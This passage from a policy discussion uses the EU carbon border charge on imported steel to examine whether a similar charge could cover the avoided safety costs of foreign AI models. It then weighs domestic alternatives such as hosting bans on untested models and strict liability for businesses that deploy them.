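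Suppose making a tonne of imported steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide and European permits cost €80 each. Once the charge is fully in force, the importer will owe €160. If the foreign producer has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer will owe €120. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to introduce their own carbon price and keep the money. The EU also exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year. It estimates that this spares about 90 percent of importers while covering 99 percent of the emissions.

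A similar charge on foreign AI would equal the safety cost the developer had avoided, minus anything it had spent on equivalent precautions. Three things make this hard to do:

- **No unit of risk.** A border charge would have the same measurement problem as a domestic tax on AI risk, and a foreign developer could also exaggerate what it had spent on safety.
- **No border.** Steel arrives at a port with papers and an importer who can pay. A model arrives as a download, often free, and users can copy it without limit.
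- **Harm without imports.** A criminal abroad can use a foreign model to attack an American hospital, and no American ever needs to buy or download it.

A government could instead put the duty on companies in its jurisdiction. It could bar cloud providers from hosting models that have not passed the required tests, or make a business that deploys an untested model strictly liable for any harm the model causes. Either rule would cover much commercial use, and the business or its customers would bear the cost of testing if the foreign developer refused to pay. Neither rule would stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own computers, so anyone harmed by that use would still bear that part of the risk.
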